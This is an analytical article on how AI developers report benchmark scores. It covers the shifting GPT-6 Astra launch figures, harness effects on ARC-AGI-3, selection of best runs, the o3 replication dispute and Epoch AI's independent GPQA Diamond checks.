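Astra clearly trails the Anthropic models in the first two rows. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many disciplines, and all three Anthropic models beat Astra by more than six points. The Intelligence Index combines several tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm. All three Anthropic models also beat Astra there, and Astra scored only 0.3 points higher than the model it replaced. A company concerned only with appearances would have cut both rows, although omitting the index would have hidden little because anyone can look it up. OpenAI left out Sol's score on Humanity's Last Exam, so readers can't tell whether Astra scored higher than Sol on that test.

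The other three losses are all among the six rows of the coding table. In the text above it, OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Astra loses these three tests by 1.1 points or less, and its clearest wins are on Terminal-Bench and an internal test of moving databases. On this evidence, Astra is among the best models for programming, but which model comes first depends on the test.

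The choice of rivals also affects how a model appears to rank. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, Astra's 74.1% is the highest score in OpenAI's table. Its lead over Gemini's 73.8% is about a third of one task. The AI software company Vellum pointed out that Meta had reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 earlier that week. OpenAI's tables for Astra leave out Meta, so a reader who saw only those would think Astra was first.

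The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no score for Astra on GDPval, one of OpenAI's own benchmarks. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on real work products from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work.

That omission is notable because Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. As EconoTimes also noted, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that work with great autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". GDPval is OpenAI's own attempt to measure such work across many occupations, so it is more relevant to Brockman's claim than puzzle games are.

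OpenAI may have left out the GDPval score for an ordinary reason, such as a preference for newer tests. AutomationBench and the internal design and data-science tasks in the post also cover professional work, and Astra beat Sol on all of them. But there is some evidence for another explanation, that Astra scored poorly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra's rating for long knowledge-work projects rose by about 80 Elo points, but its rating on a benchmark weighted by economic value fell by about the same amount. In Elo, a rating system from chess, an 80-point gap gives the stronger side about a 61% chance of winning a comparison. Astra may therefore have done worse than its predecessor on some of the work that GDPval is meant to cover, but outsiders can't tell without the score.

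### How the Astra scores changed after publication

OpenAI published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it that afternoon with different scores on five benchmarks. Some of these scores changed again over the following day. Forlini (2026) traced the changes through copies saved by an internet archive and reported them in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

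The table below combines the figures that Forlini reported with those in a later version of OpenAI's post.

| Score | First version, 3 September | About three hours later | Evening of 4 September | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
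| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, stayed at 97.6%, but its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 points because Fable 5.1's score fell. An earlier draft of the post, written for journalists, gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published version gave 99.9%.

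OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". It would not say why it had withdrawn the post, except that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Earlier it had blamed a bug in its publishing software, then an internet outage.

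Random variation of a few points could explain the fall in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% only if the test was small. With 200 items, failures would have fallen from about eight to four, which could easily be chance. With 5,000, they would have fallen from 210 to 100, which is too large a drop to be chance. Outsiders can't do this calculation properly because OpenAI did not state the number of items, even in Astra's system card. However, Sol's rate fell by a similar amount at the same time, and both rates then returned to exactly their original values. That looks more like OpenAI switching between two sets of results, perhaps with different test conditions or grading, than like chance.

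The word "hallucination" may also mislead. OpenAI's internal test appears to measure how often a model makes false claims about its own capabilities, so neither the 4.2% nor the 2% figure is the chance that Astra will invent a fact. On a general knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate was much higher, at 51%, down from 92% for Sol, according to TNW.

The FrontierMath changes are larger than they look, because the test seems to be small. Every score OpenAI printed for it is within a tenth of a point of a multiple of 1/41, as expected if the test has 41 problems. On that assumption, Fable 5.1's score went from 36 solved problems to 32, then 34, then back to 36. According to Forlini, OpenAI usually takes scores for other companies' models from published leaderboards instead of running the tests itself. If it did so here, the score changed because the leaderboard changed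 or because OpenAI chose a different result from it, not because of random variation between OpenAI's runs.

In another mismatch, OpenAI's post lists Fable 5's FrontierMath score as 87.8% in the English version and 90.2% in the Japanese version, a difference of one problem.

### Did the changes favour Astra?

Anka Reuel, who led the work on the database of published results, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They told Forlini that this can take very little time and helps with marketing. TNW also thought that the changes were mostly in one direction.

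That is a fair description of the hallucination and FrontierMath figures on the evening of the launch. The timing was unfortunate because many people first saw the post when it listed a hallucination rate of 2% and 78% for Fable 5.1, and a correction a day later would not reach all of them.

Other changes went against Astra. The two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional. Sol's score on recent software vulnerabilities doubled, which made Astra's 39.0% look like a smaller advance. On Terminal-Bench, Astra gained 0.2 points, but both rivals seem to have gained more. Vellum had copied what seems to be the earlier row, with Opus 5 at 52.3% and Fable 5 at 42.0%, and the later version gives them 52.6% and 44.5%. Forlini remarked that OpenAI had cared enough to make the swap, but the change looks like petty self-promotion only if the rivals' scores are ignored.

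By the later version of the post, OpenAI had reversed every change that clearly favoured Astra over its rivals, and the changes it kept slightly reduced Astra's lead. This doesn't fit well with a plan to inflate the scores, unless OpenAI meant to inflate them for only a day. A rushed launch seems more likely, with several teams supplying numbers and nobody having settled which ones to use. Forlini reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and pass them to a central team for publication.

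Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at the data company Snorkel AI, also found the late changes unsurprising. He told Forlini that the version of the model, its time and computing limits, the harness and the grading are typically all still changing in the days before a launch. But he thought companies should tell readers when they revise a score, and he proposed an industry norm of also reporting what changed in the test.

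OpenAI has done something close to this for one number. In a footnote, it now explains that Sol scored only 5.5% on recent software vulnerabilities because the benchmark stops a run after 300 turns, and that Sol scored 11.5% "when hitting fewer limits". OpenAI had told Forlini that it might restore the lower figure because the higher one required a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, but in the footnote it says that customers using the maximum setting would not face the 300-turn limit. Readers now have both scores, but it is unclear which better represents the product. The test has only 20 vulnerabilities, so the scores correspond to averages of about one and two successes.

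The footnotes contain no such explanation for Fable 5.1's 78% or Astra's 2%. OpenAI changed both figures after launch day without marking the change in the post.

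## One model under different test conditions

OpenAI named the harness as one of the causes of the shifting scores in its Astra post. Testers can measure the harness's effect by running the same model in different ones. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, and the model's best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of five keys, click a cell or undo its last move, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so it has to experiment, work out what completes a level and plan how to get there. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55, guarded more closely, for a competition. The semi-private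 games are unpublished, but they pass through the servers of the companies whose models play them, so some could leak.

A model's score for a level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)².

A model that finishes a level in 20 moves when the human baseline is 10 scores 25% on that level. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, when finishing the level would earn only 4%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. The final score is the average over all the games, not the share of games the model wins. A model that finished every level but always took 26% more moves than the baseline would score about 63%.

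### What the model can remember in each harness

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how it handled the model's memory in July. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid and a record of earlier turns.
2. The model reasons privately and then writes a reply containing one move.
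3. The harness makes the move and adds the reply to the record, but discards the private reasoning.
4. If the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record can hold only about 42 grids. The model can leave notes for itself because, according to the instructions, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". Astra used such notes well. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced.

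The Provider Adapter harness uses two memory features that OpenAI offers to anyone who builds on its models. One lets the model use its reasoning from earlier turns, although ARC Prize can't read that reasoning. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, use both.

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings in each harness.

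| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
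| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Effort also made less difference in the Provider Adapter, where scores varied by about three points across effort settings, compared with 45 points in the Standard harness.

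Each figure comes from a single run, since ARC Prize does not average scores across runs. With 55 games, each game is worth about 1.8 points, so high effort could easily have beaten maximum effort in the Provider Adapter by chance. The gap between the harnesses, which at maximum effort equals the full score on about 20 games, is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Surprisingly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort. With private reasoning off, it may have worked through more of the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have reasoned privately and then lost the result. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and a single run at each setting is not enough to test this one.

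Setting the model to reason longer also made runs in the Provider Adapter cheaper, probably because better planning meant fewer turns.

ARC Prize also compared speed and token use across the public and semi-private games. In 167 cases, Astra completed the same game at the same effort setting in both harnesses, and in those it was about 3.66 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six settings, there were 480 cases in total. Astra's near-perfect scores with the Provider Adapter suggest that it failed to finish most of the other 313 in the Standard harness, so its lower scores there came largely from unfinished games and not just from wasted moves.

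### Fair comparison or realistic conditions

ARC Prize at first wanted no special harnesses on its official leaderboard because it feared that developers would build human knowledge of the games into the harness software and then credit the model. Its paper describes harnesses that researchers built after seeing three of the public games, which ARC Prize then tested on the full public set. A harness from a team at Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game.

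That is strong evidence against trusting a harness built for particular games, but not much evidence about general memory features. OpenAI made this argument in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. In OpenAI's own tests on the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when the company preserved its reasoning and used compaction. Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text in the second setup. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and without it Sol had to work out the game again at every move.

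François Chollet, who created the first ARC-AGI test, accepted much of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize plans to report results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, starting with Astra.

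The case for a common harness is that it removes one difference between the models. If each model is tested in its own harness and OpenAI's has better memory software than a competitor's, the gap between their scores is partly due to the software. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only the notes it chooses to keep.

But the same harness can suit one model better than another. A model that usually includes explanations in its visible replies will lose less when the harness discards its private reasoning. The Decoder also reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude, which would have made the official comparison less equal than it appeared.

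The Standard harness is also a questionable basis for comparing AI with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember why they had made their previous moves. The Provider Adapter gives a model something closer to that ability, and it is also closer to what OpenAI's customers use. Its score therefore seems more informative for comparing AI with people and for judging how the model performs for customers. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, provided that the harness does treat them alike.

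Astra's score depended on both the model's ability and a harness that let it use that ability. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two kinds of memory feature, so those features don't produce a near-perfect score by themselves. TNW's headline, which said that OpenAI's "AGI number" came from a harness and not the model, therefore overstates the harness's role.

Other harnesses give the model much more than memory. ARC Prize also tested Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad.

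Outside companies have used harnesses to raise scores further. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's test but cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Agno, which makes software for AI agents, reported that a small model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42 when it could use notes from a stronger model. Such notes may be useful in a business that repeats the same kind of task. But ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how a player handles a game it has never seen, which is harder than playing with someone else's notes.

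### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not comparable

OpenAI's launch table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the 92-point difference reflects both a better model and the better memory that the Provider Adapter provides. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still leads by 55 points, with 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

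Comparing both models in the Provider Adapter would also be fair, but ARC Prize has not published a score for Sol in that harness. In OpenAI's July experiment, the two memory features multiplied Sol's score on the public games by 2.9. Applying the same ratio to its 7.8% on the semi-private games gives a rough estimate of 22%, but the true score could be quite different because the two sets contain different games.

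OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with two changed settings, but not that Sol's score came from a run without them. The omission is hard to excuse, since OpenAI had published an article five weeks earlier arguing that a score obtained without those settings understated Sol's ability. For a safety test elsewhere in the same launch post, OpenAI used one generic harness for its own and Anthropic's models, "for a fair comparison". It should also have used the same settings for Astra and Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 row, or at least added an Astra score from a run without the changes.

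The mismatch misled journalists who cover AI. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. The Decoder's July article contained a different mismatch. It reported that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, and Opus 5's came from the semi-private games in ARC Prize's test.

Opus 5 was at another disadvantage in the Astra table. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that ARC Prize tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because time was short. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort in the Standard harness. If ARC Prize's July and September set-ups were equivalent, Astra led Opus 5 by about 25 points at that setting, compared with 70 in OpenAI's table. Even this comparison is imperfect, since the two companies may mean different amounts of computing by "high".

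Readers will still make the same mistake if they compare scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, without checking the harnesses. Its single ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, so the test was no longer much use for ranking the best models.

### How much the set-up matters on other tests

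ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but harnesses also matter on more ordinary work. Epoch AI studied their effect on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems. Switching harnesses (which Epoch AI calls scaffolds) changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both models date from 2025, and the effect may be smaller for newer ones, since Epoch AI found that harnesses matter most for weaker models. But many of the gaps between rivals in OpenAI's coding table for Astra are only a point or two, far less than switching harnesses can produce.

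The set-up matters less when the model just answers a question. When Epoch AI changed the prompt and the temperature on GPQA Diamond, scores varied by six points, about as much as when it repeated the test unchanged. Each question takes one exchange, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake or a lost piece of information can spoil everything that follows.

The programming interface through which a tester's software reaches the model can also change the score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, compared its own interface with the widely used one that OpenAI introduced and reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, where a model deals with a simulated user. OpenAI reported that its newer interface raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to three points. Both companies benefit when customers use the interfaces they recommend, so these figures would be more convincing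 from an outsider. The ARC-AGI-3 results at least show that effects of this size are possible.

For models that anyone can download, the tester also has to choose a company to run them. Epoch AI sent GPQA Diamond questions to several open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned errors, empty replies or answers that stopped halfway. It counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, which made the differences between companies larger than in its normal testing. One service that forwarded requests to Amazon's hosting platform didn't pass on the reasoning effort setting correctly, so OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS performed the same at all three levels. A tester who didn't notice might have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

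Sometimes the set-up changes which tasks count. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed every missing problem, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

Developers can also help a model by adding instructions to its prompt. On the FrontierCode programming test, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and follow each project's conventions. OpenAI said that these instructions resembled part of what Astra receives in Codex and that it had not optimised them for the test. They are therefore realistic for a Codex user, but OpenAI did not state whether the rival models received similar instructions, so a reader can't tell how much of a one-point difference comes from the prompt.

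Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and a leading commercial product to measure what AI can do at its best. It warns that adjusting the harness for each model can turn into a search for higher scores on the test.

### Choosing the best of several scores

OpenAI reports a model's highest score at any effort level, so the scores in its column can come from different effort settings. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from high effort, while maximum effort gave 98.6%. The journalists' draft had the lower figure, so OpenAI may simply have switched from reporting the score at maximum effort to reporting the highest score.

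This rule is reasonable when one setting really is better. In the Standard harness, maximum effort beat medium effort by 24 points, so luck had little to do with choosing it. But if several settings are equally good, the rule selects the luckiest run.

Suppose that a model has the same true score at six settings, and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Some errors are positive and some negative, so a single score is right on average. The highest of six is not. Write Φ(z) for the chance that one normally distributed error is less than z standard deviations above zero. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are below z is

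Φ(z)^6.

Under this distribution, the largest error averages about 1.27 standard deviations. One standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the reported score is about 1.9 points too high on average.

| Equally good settings tried | Average overstatement from reporting the best (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 |

Suppose a rival gets only one run, the two models are equally good, and their scores have the same random error. Each of the seven runs is then equally likely to score highest, so the model with six runs has a six-in-seven (86%) chance of winning. An average advantage of 1.9 points is also larger than Astra's 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash on GPQA Diamond, though Gemini's score may have benefited from a similar choice.

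The calculation covers only errors that differ from run to run. If a benchmark happens to contain questions that suit the model, all six scores will be too high, and choosing the best one doesn't add to that error. Averaging several runs at each setting reduces the overstatement. With 16 runs, the random error would fall from 1.5 points to about 0.4 and the overstatement to about 0.5. OpenAI's notes to the Astra tables don't give the number of runs. The simplest remedy is to choose a setting from the first results, then rerun the test at that setting and publish only the new score.

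A developer can also choose which prompts to use in a test. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 prompts on each of 11 tasks with six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median across these prompts. A model could climb from fifth place to third if it got its best prompts and the others kept their usual ones. If the others got their worst prompts instead, any of the six could come first when given its best.

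These were small models of a different kind, so the effect may be larger or smaller in reasoning models. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also point out that this can happen without cheating. A developer may publish the result from the prompt that worked best during development.

### From unlabelled axes to prices

Two early charts of reasoning models' scores left out or mixed up the amount of computing used. OpenAI's 2024 plot of o1's accuracy against the computing used for each answer had no numbers on the computing axis, so readers couldn't tell whether the last few points of accuracy took ten times as much computing or a thousand times as much, a difference that would matter to customers.

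In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok 3 with a chart of scores on that year's AIME mathematics exam. The full height of Grok 3's bars showed its score with a majority vote among 64 answers, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high had only a single-attempt score. That score was higher than Grok 3's on single attempts. OpenAI employees objected publicly, and an xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own. The difference in method mattered, because such a vote had raised o1's score on the previous year's exam by nine points.

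Some outside testers were already reporting more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) listed the samples, tokens, cost and time per task for o3 at two levels of compute, one 172 times the other. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots each score against its cost and uses a line to connect one model's results at different effort settings. Readers can see whether a higher score came from a better model or from spending more on the same one.

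ARC Prize calculates costs from the prices customers pay. These figures are right for a buyer, but a company can change its prices without changing how much computing a model needs. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Each of the 12 Astra runs cost more than $10,000, the maximum ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run.

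Launch posts have changed less. OpenAI's table doesn't give the effort setting or cost behind Astra's 99.9%, so readers have to find them in ARC Prize's report. The price list is a poor substitute because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same work. Astra costs two and a half times as much as Sol per token, but TNW reported that it was 75% more expensive per task at maximum effort in Artificial Analysis's tests.

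## Independent re-runs of companies' scores

An outsider who repeats a company's test can catch an inflated score, but only if the model, the tasks and the amount of computing are close to those the company used. These conditions were the main issue in a dispute over OpenAI's o3. OpenAI presented the model in December 2024, and outsiders who tested the released version in April 2025 got much lower scores.

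### What OpenAI showed in December 2024

One of the two striking results in the o3 livestream was on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI had assembled with funding from OpenAI. According to a later account on the news site BusinessGhana, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems when it used a great deal of computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the exact figure as 25.2%. Other models had solved about 2%.

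The other result was on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first puzzle test. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize ran this test itself, on 100 semi-private puzzles, at two levels of computing that OpenAI chose. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times as much computing.

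The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens for 600 samples and the larger one 5.7 billion for 102,400, or about 56,000 tokens per sample in both. OpenAI therefore spent the extra computing on more samples, not longer ones. The score rose by 11.8 points, or roughly five points for every tenfold increase in computing. ARC Prize didn't explain how OpenAI got from 1,024 samples to a final answer.

ARC Prize had to estimate the cost because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Its first estimate for the larger run was about $3,000 per puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of a more expensive model, o1-pro, and the estimate rose to possibly $30,000, BusinessGhana reported. Since December 2025 it has used the price of o3-pro, which gives $4,560 for the same amount of computing. At the pricing behind the $30,000 estimate, the smaller run would have cost about $17,000 in total, over the $10,000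 limit for the public leaderboard, where ARC Prize had ranked it first.

### What testers found in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI published FrontierMath results in which o3 solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that o4-mini, a smaller model released the same day, scored highest, at 15% to 19%. The older o3-mini also scored higher than o3.

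ARC Prize published *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* on 22 April 2025. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it returned answers for 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to 60%, still almost 16 points below the lower of the two December scores.

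High effort might have come closer, but the test mostly failed. The model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The true figure was probably well below 93%, because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard for this reason. The April tests show that customers got much less at low and medium effort, but they don't show what the released o3 could do at its best.

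### What had changed between the tests

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the model from December. The new version could take images as input, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also offered less computing per answer and, unlike the December model, had not been trained directly on ARC puzzles. OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou said the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology.

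Epoch AI, as quoted by BusinessGhana, suggested other possible causes of the FrontierMath gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power, or a different set of problems. Epoch AI tested o3 on 290 problems, while OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

Harder problems may have contributed to the lower score, but they can't explain the whole drop if the 290 problems include all of the earlier 180. A model that solved 25.2% of the 180, or about 45, and failed all 110 additional problems would still score nearly 16% on the larger set. Epoch AI measured about 10%.

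Extra computing is the best explanation for the difference in scores. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score for o3, which BusinessGhana reports matched Epoch AI's April result. If the December model scored about 10% with ordinary settings, extra computing was enough to raise its score to 25%, and the released model need not have been worse at mathematics. The match could be a coincidence, since the two tests may have used different problems, but Chen's remark in the livestream also supports this explanation.

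A similar gap for o3-mini suggests that the harness mattered as well. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at high effort and with a tool for running Python code, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI's own test gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI published its figure when it released o3-mini, so a discontinued early version is an unlikely explanation. The extra problems can't explain the whole gap either, since by the same arithmetic they would have cut 32% only to about 20%. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest tier, not far below its overall score, whereas Epoch AI found that the model at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the others. OpenAI's set-up seems to have helped most on the hard problems, which would make sense if it gave the model more room to work or better tools.

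The causes of the ARC-AGI-1 gap are harder to separate. Both tests used the semi-private set, so the choice of puzzles can't explain the gap. But OpenAI had changed the model, the amount of computing and the training on ARC puzzles all at once. To separate the effects of these changes, ARC Prize would have needed to test the December model with less computing or without the puzzle training, and it never published such a test.

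### Did the December results fail to replicate?

Marcus argued in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* that OpenAI's December results for o3 were hard to reproduce. He quoted Mike Knoop of ARC Prize, who said the high-effort test had used up a budget of more than $50,000 and returned results for fewer than half of the tasks. Marcus put the released model's best stable score at 56%, slightly above the 53% that ARC Prize published, and said an MIT laboratory may have reached 61% the previous November. He wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company whose founder was convicted of fraud.

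Marcus was right that customers who paid for o3 in April could not count on the performance shown in the livestream. OpenAI should have said so prominently when it released the model. Marcus's broader advice to distrust such presentations until outsiders have checked them is also sensible.

The comparison with Theranos is much less fair, at least for the ARC result. ARC Prize ran the December model on unpublished puzzles and described both scores as verified. A low score for a different model using less computing doesn't show that the earlier scores were false. Products people can buy have also since reached such scores. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released o3 had scored under 3%.

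There is more room for suspicion about FrontierMath, because OpenAI ran that test itself and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's claim was not false, since the chart included the lower score and Chen mentioned the heavy use of computing. But a lower score in a chart does little for viewers when the speaker reads out only the higher one. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that o3 had scored "a shade over 25%".

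### A check of eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond to check whether outsiders usually get much lower scores than companies, as the o3 case might suggest. It compared its own score with the published one for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
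| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference is larger than one standard error, so none is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare and found no sign that companies had used majority voting to raise their scores.

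Small overstatements are another matter. Mistral didn't publish a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Among the seven scores that developers did report, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average excess is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is

√(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 ≈ 1.0 point.

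The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 3.1 points. The data are therefore consistent both with honest reporting and with companies routinely adding two or three points to their scores.

The table below shows how often a check like this would detect inflated scores. It gives the chance of a significant result for one model, with a standard error of 2.7 points, and for the average of the seven models.

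| True inflation (points) | Chance of detecting it in one model | Chance of detecting it in the average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 16% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 84% |
| 5 | 46% | nearly 100% |

If every company had added five points to its scores, the average would almost certainly have shown it. But if a single company had added three points, this would have gone undetected four times out of five, and many of the leads companies advertise are smaller than that.

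These standard errors mostly reflect the choice of questions, which was the same for the company and Epoch AI, so the check is more likely to miss real differences. But Epoch AI also treated each published score as if it had no random error, which makes the check more likely to flag differences that are due to chance. The question-by-question comparison that Miller recommends would have been more precise.

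Epoch AI's comparison of eight models also leaves out at least one large discrepancy. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran that model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of three points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings, but couldn't identify them because those who publish scores often don't report the prompt and temperature. The comparison omits this model because it includes only the best one from each developer, and Anthropic had since released better ones.

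### Why some scores are easier to repeat

GPQA Diamond is simple to re-run because the model answers each question with a letter, which a program compares with the answer key. Epoch AI also publishes the model's full answers, so readers can check the marking for mistakes.

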